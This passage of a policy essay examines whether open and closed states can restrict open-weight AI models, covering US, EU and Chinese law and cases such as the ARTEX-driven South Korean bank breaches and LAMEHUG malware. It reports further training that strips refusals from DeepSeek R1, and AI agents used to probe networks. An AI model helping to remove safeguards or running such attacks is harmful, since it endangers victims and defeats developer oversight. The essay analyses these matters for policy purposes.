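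The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic had added safeguards that block some security questions and send them to a weaker model. It also promised to let federal testers examine its frontier models before release, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The company never accepted the government's reasoning, arguing that other models, including its own older Opus 4.8, could find the same flaw and write the attack.

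The episode is strong evidence that democratic governments have power over AI companies. The US government had a product withdrawn worldwide three days after its launch. The company disputed the grounds and said the government gave no detailed written reasons. By comparison, the Chinese government took four months to block the sale of Manus.

But the order worked because Anthropic could switch the models off. If it had instead published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have downloaded them about 300,000 times before the order arrived, assuming gpt-oss-120b's rate of three million downloads a month. Anthropic could have taken down its own copy, but it could not have disabled the downloaded ones.

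Like Beijing, Washington therefore needs notice of a model before its release, and here too it did more in 2026 than the premise suggests. Besides securing Anthropic's promise, it required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Officials can test open-weight models before launch as well as closed ones, so they could examine Amazon's next Ergo in the same way and ask the company not to publish the weights.

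It is less clear whether they could compel Amazon to agree. Anthropic had reasons to settle that had little to do with the law. Bove mentions its federal contracts and its planned public share offering. Open hostility with the administration could have disrupted both. A university laboratory with less at stake might have gone to court. Its best argument would probably have been that publishing weights is a form of speech.

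### From encryption code to model weights

That argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The US government treated encryption software as a munition and told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued. He argued that programmers explain ideas to each other in source code, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers code just as it covers a paper in English. The licence requirement would then be a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional.

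In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled that code is speech. The court withdrew their opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules on encryption before the rehearing. Because the opinion was withdrawn, the best-known ruling on the question is not binding on any court.

Other courts have also treated code as speech, but with limits. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* describes *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court held that code counts as speech because it often conveys information that a person can understand. But the court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

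Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, extended the reasoning to weights. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Publishing computer code is speech.
2. Weights are like code, so publishing them is speech too.
3. A law that bans publication, or requires a licence for it, restrains speech in advance.
4. Courts should therefore strike the law down unless the government can meet a very demanding test.

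Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls this theory quite weak, although its contributors disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy. The comparison between weights and code is the easiest step to attack. Another Lawfare article argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights only give instructions to a machine. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how Bernstein's method works, but nobody learns much by reading the 750 billion numbers in GLM-5.2. The Bernstein panel limited its ruling to source code.

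Some releases of weights are a form of communication, such as when a scientist publishes them for colleagues to study with software. But a biologist who mails a virus sample to a colleague is also communicating something, and that does not make rules about mailing viruses unconstitutional.

Some lawyers rely instead on what a model writes. A third article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech because of how developers make them and what they consist of. Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. By contrast, Salib (2024) argues that a generative model's outputs are nobody's protected speech, because it can produce almost any statement, including many that neither its developer nor its user has thought of or endorsed. Salib compares the outputs to a child's words, which do not express the parents'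 thoughts. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment applies, less strictly, to laws that burden the tools people use to speak.

The legal test a court applies may matter more than whether it labels weights as speech. Under the milder test used in *Corley*, the government has to show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A rule that covers only models that can hack into a power company unaided might well pass, but requiring a licence for every large model would be harder to defend.

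Under either test, judges would also ask whether the rule does any good, so technical futility can become a legal obstacle. If Americans can already download an equally capable Chinese model, the Commerce Department will have trouble explaining what it gains by stopping an American company from publishing one.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes it as unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and carry the burden of proof there. A licensing office could still stop a dangerous release under these rules, for example by objecting within 30 days and then persuading a judge.

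Supporters of the speech argument know it is unfinished. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, who wrote after the June order that supporters needed to move beyond the slogan "code is speech" and find both cases with suitable facts and people outside the laboratories who were entitled to sue. The dispute over Fable 5 did not provide such a case, because it ended in negotiation rather than a judgment.

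### Chinese weights on American computers

Even complete control over American developers would not have kept GLM-5.3 out of the United States. Washington would need to control whether Americans can acquire the model, and officials have threatened more restrictions of this kind than they have imposed.

In late July 2026, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled American goods and technology without a licence. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had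 added none over distillation.

Adding other developers to the Entity List might not have achieved much, because the list restricts what people may send to a foreign company, not what they may take from it. Z.ai is already on the list under its other name, Zhipu, and still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which American companies can use. One of them, the hosting company Hugging Face, used GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the analysis involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it said would usually take days.

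Financial sanctions could reach further, because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and then to consider putting them on the Entity List or using emergency economic powers against them under a 1977 law. But that law does not let the president block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exception to stop an attempt to ban TikTok. Whether weights are informational materials is much the same question as whether they are speech.

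Congress can overcome the limits of the 1977 law by passing a new one. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The court relied on the government's concern that China could collect Americans' data. That precedent gives less support for restricting weights, because a model running on an American company's own computers need not send anything to China. The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology that threatens national security, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. American law therefore allows some restrictions on foreign software, but a ban on downloading a free file would go further than either of these cases.

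The Trump administration has considered a much milder measure. Officials discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. The requirement would cover Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The officials wanted to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was not clear how much support the plan had. Reuters had found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

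The House committees that investigated American firms' use of Chinese models made 12 recommendations on 20 November. These would bar the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the AI components in a product, and systematic tests of Chinese models, partly to find behaviour that ordinary evaluations may miss. The two committee chairmen urged the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and to have agencies use those developers' products (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

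The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to replace. But they concede that a model is harder to remove, because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. A renamed copy of Qwen may reach a company through several suppliers, which makes it harder for an inspector to find than a Huawei radio on a tower.

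The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a House bill, takes the same approach of competing with Chinese models. It would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish comparisons of their cost, performance and risks with those of models from "foreign adversaries". A subcommittee passed it on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

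The US government has been much firmer about chips than about open weights. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed a rule of 16 November that blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 | Effect on an American who wants a copy |
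|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Z.ai listed; no known listings over distillation | None |
| Financial sanctions | Threatened in July | Could forbid dealings with the developer, but copies would remain elsewhere |
| Disclosure by companies | Under discussion in November | None for private users |
| Limits on federal contractors and infrastructure | Recommended by the House committees | None outside that work |
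| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed by a subcommittee in September | None |
| Limits on remote use of chips | Rule issued in November | None for existing models |

### The campaign against a ban

One reason for this restraint is that many American companies want the models. When officials suggested that they were about to restrict Chinese open models, an industry campaign opposed the restrictions, including through an open letter. It argued that open-weight models promote competition and let entrepreneurs adapt AI cheaply to specialised uses, so a ban would hurt American businesses as well as Chinese developers. These companies have an interest in cheap models, but Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests that the benefits are real.

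Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that the campaign went too far. It says that ordinary use of an open model, like that of a closed one, carries foreseeable risks, so the developer should have to reduce them to an acceptable level before release. That distinction is sensible and would allow Washington to require testing without banning anything, but it doesn't solve the problem of a developer in Beijing that skips the tests.

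Others oppose controls because they expect the controls to fail. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that miss their aims and have serious side effects, and for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous, and a later one warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to train a frontier model, so they would build on Chinese models.

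This last argument was stronger by December than when *Just Security* made it in August. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro then led the open-weight models, so an American ban on publication would have removed Ergo and Muse Spark Open but left the best model available. But the argument depends on China continuing to publish. If Beijing closed China's best models, restricting American ones would have more effect.

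Not everyone in the industry opposes a ban. Uren cites an Axios source who said that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby the administration for one every three to five months. A ban would remove free competitors to the models those laboratories sell.

### What the European Union can do

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general law on AI. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Offering the weights for download can count as placing the model on the market.

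The Act exempts the developers of most open models from some of its requirements. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and a developer outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemptions, a model needs an open licence. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a licence doesn't count as open if it makes some commercial users negotiate separate terms. Kimi K3's licence has such a clause, so Moonshot probably doesn't qualify.

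These exemptions also do not apply if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft. The 3-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Act's threshold. But the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities, size or number of users, so staying below the threshold would not guarantee the exemptions.

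The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including with simulated attacks, to assess and mitigate the risks, and to report serious incidents. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights, but it makes publication harder to justify, because the developer cannot filter or monitor private copies when something goes wrong.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than four weeks after these powers took effect.

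The European Commission's powers matter more to a developer outside Europe if it wants European business. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and could lose customers there. A start-up that only posts files online could ignore a fine, at least until it wanted to do business in Europe. The Commission might get the developer's own page taken down, but it could not recall the copies others had already downloaded.

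Italy faced the same limit with an earlier Chinese model. In January 2025 its data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot over the company's handling of personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model from Hugging Face and run them without sending the company any data. That outcome was good for the authority's purpose of protecting personal data, but it would have been a failure for a government worried about misuse of the model.

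Some open political systems, including those in Europe, lack the free-speech obstacle to restricting weights that the United States may face. European law protects free expression but permits more restrictions on it than American law does, and the AI Act already lets officials have a model withdrawn. If the First Amendment turned out to protect weights, the United States would be unusual among democracies.

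### Unable, unwilling or unlikely to succeed

| Case | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The 2025 exemption for published weights | Unwillingness |
| New releases by American developers | Unwillingness, with some legal doubt |
| Use of Chinese weights by American companies | Unwillingness |
| Downloads by determined individuals | Technical futility |
| Releases by developers with no business in the EU | Technical futility |

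No case in the table is best explained by a government lacking the legal power to stop the release or use of open weights. That explanation comes closest for American developers, because a court might rule that weights are speech. But the US government has not tried to block a release of weights, so no court has yet stopped it from doing so. The administration made Anthropic suspend two models and then told agencies to prefer American open models to Chinese ones, so it would presumably have tested the law if it had wanted Ergo kept closed.

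The difference between companies and individuals matters most for Chinese weights. Airbnb has lawyers and auditors and needs good relations with the government, so it would probably stop using Qwen within months if Congress told it to. A ban would therefore work fairly well against dependence on Chinese technology, which is what the House committees mainly fear. It would work badly against crime, because people willing to commit serious crimes would also ignore a ban on downloads.

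Governments in open states can still punish people afterwards for using open weights to commit crimes. Laws against hacking, for example, apply whatever tool the hacker uses. But the punishment may come long after the harm. Uren reports that in July 2026 a British court sentenced two young hackers to five and a half years each for breaking into the network of London's transport authority in 2024, about two years earlier.

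The second premise is therefore too strong. The United States could probably stop many of its own developers from publishing weights, at least until a court ruled against it, and the EU has given itself the power to try to do the same. Both could keep most large companies from using a foreign model, but neither could stop a determined person from getting the weights on a storage drive from a friend abroad. A government unrestrained by a constitution may not be able to stop that either.

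## Are people in closed systems less able to obtain and misuse open weights?

China lets its developers publish weights, but the third premise could still be partly right. A closed state might keep weights away from its own people, or catch anyone who misuses them. China has more controls on the internet and AI than any open state, but most of them apply to people who offer something to the public, and so don't cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

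### What China's rules cover

| Control | Whom it binds | Effect on someone running a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Real-name registration | Phone, internet and bank companies, online platforms | None while the model runs offline |
| Filing and security assessment | Providers of public AI services | None |
| Labels on AI-made content | Providers, and people who post such content | None until they post something |
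| Blocking of foreign sites | Network operators | May hinder the download |
| Duties of hosting platforms | Sites such as ModelScope | The site may keep a record of the download |
| Criminal law | Everyone | Applies to harm they do, once police find them |

China's main AI rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A person who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it only for their own use provides no service either, so the Measures don't require them to register or get a licence.

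A company that offers a chatbot to the public must sign agreements with registered users and stop the model from generating illegal content. If it discovers that a user is breaking the law, it must act against the account, keep the records and report to the authorities. Apart from the duty to report, these are much the same safeguards that American developers apply to closed models on their servers. They don't apply to a private copy, because it doesn't run on the company's servers.

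Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had done so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Officials do enforce the rules, though the enforcement described here is all against services. China Daily's *Efforts ramped up against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) reports more than 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of the year and over 30 penalties, including shutdowns. Prosecutors are also pursuing the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic content it generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

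Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and people who post such material have had to declare that it is AI-generated. Someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can choose whether to label its output.

A draft cybercrime law that the Ministry of Public Security published in January 2026 would go further. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026), phone makers as well as online services would have to deal with unlabelled AI content. Article 14 would forbid making, selling, providing or using tools that are specifically for cybercrime or that can evade state supervision. Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, reads this as a ban based on what a tool can do, so police would not have to prove criminal intent.

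That article is the closest China has come to a rule on private use. Police might decide that a model altered to write attack code is such a tool, but they would still have to find it on somebody's computer. NPC Observer's tracking page, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists the bill as not yet enacted. Nie expects it to pass by late 2027.

### Getting hold of the weights

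China blocks Hugging Face. A company spokesperson confirmed this in October 2023 and said the company could do little against government regulations, according to *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023). A thread on the company's forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, describes the main site as still blocked. Users there also report losing access to a second address, where people try out models in a browser, though nobody had formally measured that block.

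The block inconveniences users more than it stops them. Programmers' documentation such as MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets* explains how to download the same files from a mirror, a copy of the site at another address. Chinese users also have ModelScope, a hosting site that Alibaba helped to found. Between June 2025 and March 2026 it grew from 16 million users to 25 million and from 70,000 models to 170,000, according to gmt8press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). Hugging Face has more than 2 million models, but few people planning a crime need one that ModelScope lacks.

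ModelScope also carries foreign models, including Mistral's. Instructions on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, use Meta's Llama 3.2 as their example. The best open-weight models are now Chinese anyway, so a person in Chengdu can get Kimi K3.1 Pro without crossing the national firewall.

Beijing tries much harder to keep out foreign AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude than open weights, but even its efforts against those services have had limited success. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found "transfer stations" openly reselling access to Claude on Taobao, one of China's largest shopping sites. A reseller needs a working connection abroad for every customer question, whereas weights only have to cross the border once, and people can then copy them inside the country indefinitely.

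Hosting platforms in China have duties that Hugging Face lacks. According to chinapolicy's *institutionalising open source*, the internet regulator's recurring "clear and bright" campaigns, which began as clean-ups of online content, now cover sites that host models. Officials can penalise a host that fails to verify its users' identities or is slow to remove a problematic model. Police might therefore be able to find out who downloaded a given file.

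A download is hardly suspicious when 25 million people use the site. Suppose one user in 100,000, or 250 people, has criminal plans, and police have a method of spotting them that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other users. The method would flag about 250,000 innocent users along with the 250. Download records can therefore help police confirm a suspicion about a particular person, but they are nearly useless for finding new suspects.

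China does not prevent its people from obtaining open weights, and it mostly does not try to. The third premise is therefore wrong about China on acquisition.

### Crimes that need an audience and crimes that do not

The case that closed systems can control how people use open weights is stronger, at least for political uses. As Webster argues, AI-assisted organising would be traceable because a dissident still has to reach people on monitored platforms that check identities. The police don't need to know which model the dissident used, or even that one was used. Webster adds that discontent too widespread for targeted repression would threaten the Party with or without AI.

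Real-name accounts do not always identify the person using them. Xinhua's *China cracks down on personal data crimes, discloses typical cases* (2026) describes suspects who bought verified WeChat and Douyin accounts in bulk and resold them to fraud syndicates abroad. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that a gang in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, used AI to create such accounts. The gang bought strangers' personal details for less than two dollars each, animated their photographs and used the animations to pass the platforms' face checks. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts this way.

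A post from one of these accounts leads back to the wrong person. That may be enough for a fraudster who needs the account for an afternoon. But members of a political movement need to stay in touch for months, which gives police time to compare locations, payments and contacts, or to recruit an informer. Webster's argument therefore still holds for sustained organising, though it never covered crimes that are over quickly.

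Fraud lies somewhere in between. A fraudster doesn't need a mass audience, but he has to contact a victim and collect the money, and Chinese police watch for both. China Daily reports that the police use risk models to look for patterns such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts, repeated attempts to obtain images of someone's face, and video requests from abroad. Local police can then warn potential victims before they send any money. This could work just as well against a fraudster with a private model, because it relies on call patterns rather than the software behind the calls.

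Hackers deal mainly with machines, so there may be no phone call to flag. Police might trace an attack to a household, since internet lines are registered to real people, but criminals can get round this. *公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪10起典型案例* (赵, 2026) describes ten hacking cases. In one, a gang in Nanjing bought second-hand routers, installed malware on them and resold them, which gave it a network of other people's devices to use for online crime. An attack sent through such a router appears to come from whoever bought it.

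Biological misuse would leave the least trace online. Someone can ask a privately run model about a pathogen without contacting anyone, so the police would have to notice what he buys or what he does in a laboratory. Unlike real-name social media accounts, checks on laboratories and their suppliers help with this, but they don't require a closed political system.

### AI-enabled crime in China

People in China use AI to commit crimes. Jiang Guoli, who heads the police ministry's criminal investigation bureau, said in July 2026 that offenders mainly use it to forge identities, break into government and company systems, and steal data or property. In the first half of that year, police investigated more than 170 cases of online rumours made with AI tools and dealt with over 190 people.

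The rumour cases are weak evidence about open weights. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man surnamed Xue who used AI to make a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Police spoke of "AI tools" without saying whether he had downloaded a model or used an app. Most people in those cases received administrative penalties. In many open states such a video would more likely have led to a lawsuit from the carmaker, so counting rumour cases also makes China look worse by a standard that other countries don't apply.

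The hacking cases in 赵's report are more serious. They include a ransomware attack on company servers and a phishing operation with 35 suspects. None of the descriptions mentions an AI model. The suspects may not have used one, or the police may not have thought it worth recording. One gang in Mianyang, though, broke into a company's AI servers, stole the keys to its computing power and sold them. Buyers could have run a model too big for a home computer without showing a cloud company any identification.

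Criminal cases in China fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025, to the lowest level since 2000, according to official figures in Xinhua's *Chinese police launch nationwide crackdown on new forms of organized crime* (2026). DeepSeek published R1 and Alibaba published Qwen3 that year, so any crime these models made possible was too small to reverse the trend. This offers some reassurance, but the total includes offences that have nothing to do with computers, and the Ministry of Public Security warned that some gangs were expanding rapidly online and becoming harder to detect.

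Almost all of this evidence comes from the police, who choose which cases to publish. Their ministry is also the main author of the draft cybercrime law, so it has a motive to publicise online crime. A company that has lost its customers' data has a motive to keep quiet, and employees who might otherwise tell the public have reason to be careful. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *China: Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance*, points out that vague offences such as "disseminating false information" let the government punish legitimate speech. An engineer who posts about a hack at a power company could easily be accused of that offence.

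Independent researchers have not filled the gap. *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of Chinese-language sites on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software. Researchers had largely overlooked these sites, and those who have now studied them have links to law enforcement. If a criminal had used GLM-5.3 to rob a Chinese bank in October, outsiders might well not know. In China, a lack of reported cases is therefore much weaker evidence against misuse than it would be in Britain, where companies, victims and journalists can publish what they find.

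### Policing private use in open states

Open states already have many of the controls that matter against these crimes. Their banks have to identify customers. Germany has required identification for prepaid phone cards since 2017. Police with a warrant can search a suspect's computer or read his messages.

The Chinese police face fewer obstacles. Nie explains that they can impose administrative detention without a prosecutor or a court. The draft law would provide for up to 15 days of detention and require service providers to help the police decrypt data. These powers let the police deal with a suspect faster, but a model running on someone's own computer gives them no reason to suspect its owner in either kind of system.

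China is ahead of the United States in checking who rents computers, because its real-name rules already require cloud companies to identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Such checks could help police find someone who rented a server to run one of the largest models, but the reports would have covered only training, and the proposal did not apply to computers that people own. The stolen keys in Mianyang show that people can evade even China's stricter checks.

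Screening of DNA orders, which works regardless of which AI model the buyer used, is already partly in place. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with the genes of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in 2025 the next administration ordered a revision of the policy. Where screening is voluntary, a buyer can look for a company that doesn't do it. A democratic parliament could pass an ordinary law requiring all suppliers to screen, which would restrict a few companies without limiting people's speech or use of computers.

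Closed systems can also make defence harder. Under Articles 24 and 25 of China's draft law, independent researchers would need official approval, or permission from the regulator or operator concerned, to probe important systems for flaws. They would also have to notify the police five working days ahead. A thief could therefore start looking for flaws while a hospital's security team with the same model was still waiting for permission. Nie warns that the rules would also let the state learn of new flaws first and keep some for its own use.

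### Political censorship as a safeguard

Chinese developers also train their models to follow political limits. The Interim Measures require services offered to the public to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and to exclude content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. HRIC (2026), a digest from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, observes that political requirements are increasingly built into the design of the systems. Foreign users tend to regard the result as a defect. The Chinese state regards a model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989 as a safeguard, just as almost everyone regards a refusal to help make a nerve agent as a safeguard.

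Further training can remove political censorship from a model, as it can other trained refusals. In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity published the weights of a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on which the original refused or repeated the Chinese government's position. Perplexity reported that this version reasoned about as well as the original.

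Beijing can have ModelScope remove a copy of a model without its political censorship, and can keep it out of public chatbots, but it can't stop someone who has the file from asking about Tiananmen at home. Losing that censorship matters less to the Chinese government than losing a model's refusal to help with weapons would matter to any government. A truthful answer about 1989 threatens the Party only if it reaches many people, whereas instructions for a weapon can be dangerous in the hands of one person. This helps to explain why the publication of open weights has not alarmed China's rulers more. Their controls on platforms and chatbots protect them much less against someone who uses a model privately for hacking or poisoning.

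### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Few closed states control their networks as well as China does, and control varies even within China. HRIC's June digest (2026) describes a study of internet traffic in Xinjiang, a heavily policed region in the north-west. Only 4 per cent of the traffic went to or from places outside China, and few people seemed to use VPNs to get round the firewall. The digest leaves open whether the blocking works or people are too frightened to try. Either way, the isolation would not keep open weights out of Xinjiang, because ModelScope is inside the firewall.

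Russia began to block foreign platforms in earnest only after its people had used them freely for years, and many still reach blocked sites through private connections. It also has no developer close to the world's leaders. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, used Alibaba's Qwen as the base for the language models it published in 2024. Russia therefore imports its open weights and has good reason to let them in. Its police have the legal powers to deal with hackers but have long been lenient towards those who attack only foreigners, so a state with strong powers over how models are used may not exercise them.

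Evidence on Iran is limited. Iranian developers often report broken downloads, which Voidly's undated guide *Is Hugging Face blocked in Iran?* attributes to a combination of filtering and sanctions. If that is right, the US government partly controls what Iranians can download. The Iranian government's most drastic option is to cut the country off from the global internet, as it largely did during the war with Israel in June 2025. A shutdown blocks new downloads and foreign chatbots, but models already on people's laptops keep working and become more useful because there are fewer alternatives.

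North Korea probably comes closest to fitting the third premise. Only a small, trusted group can use the global internet, so an ordinary citizen has almost no chance of downloading a model or owning a computer that could run a good one. Those who do have access are largely chosen by the state, and they include the hackers who steal money for it. The Chinese government could get similar protection only by cutting off the engineers, companies and universities that it wants to build on open models.

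## Where does the harm from published weights fall?

The fourth premise is that the harm from published weights falls mainly on open political systems. A single case can involve four countries: the one where a company makes the model, the one where somebody publishes or hosts it, the attacker's country and the victim's. Nobody can filter an attacker's requests or close his account when he runs a private copy of the model. If he instead rented access from a company, that company could have stopped him, so the case is weak evidence of how much harm publication adds.

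### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean banks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that the theft affected at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Most were customers of Shinhan Bank, which reported about 25,000 people affected, or Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported 40,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

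The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that directs AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. It connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), a report from the American security firm CrowdStrike, traces the campaign to servers that the attacker controlled. Files on those servers showed that ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. For other work, the attacker used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's AI company.

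The evidence suggests that the attacker did not run DeepSeek himself. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's investigators, at second hand, as writing that he "likely accessed DeepSeek" through a reseller. A reseller might pass requests on to DeepSeek's own servers or run a copy of a published model. If it ran a copy, publication would have helped the attacker indirectly, by letting a company that DeepSeek doesn't control host the model. But some company was still handling his requests and could have refused them. It is unclear how he reached GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about a month.

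In their report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee call South Korea "an early warning." The example is a good warning about criminals using cheap AI agents, but it is weak evidence about harm from downloaded weights.

The attacker's location is also uncertain. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that he was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one session he asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. He had first entered a birth date that would make him 19. South Korean police had found 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks by 8 October, but most of them hid his real one.

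ARTEX shows more clearly than the models do why published code is hard to recall. Its developer had published the code for anyone to use. On 8 October he announced that he would close the project because of the misuse, and his page disappeared from GitHub. English and Korean versions derived from his code remained available. Nine days later, a second group began a much larger campaign with ARTEX.

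### LAMEHUG

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, malware sent to Ukrainian government bodies. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba.

Here the four places are all different. Alibaba, a Chinese company, made the model, the American company Hugging Face hosted it, the attackers were probably Russian and the targets were Ukrainian. The malware used the copy on Hugging Face's servers, so this too was a hosted service. Hugging Face could have cut the attackers off, but Alibaba could not, because it wasn't running the model.

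That control would not have stopped a determined state for long. This version of Qwen has 32 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a good gaming computer could run it. If Hugging Face had closed the account, APT28 could have set up its own server. Many other models could have done such simple work, and Russian military hackers had attacked Ukraine for years without AI. LAMEHUG shows that a state will use an open-weight model in an attack on another country, but it doesn't show that the model made the attack more harmful.

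### The espionage campaigns of 2026

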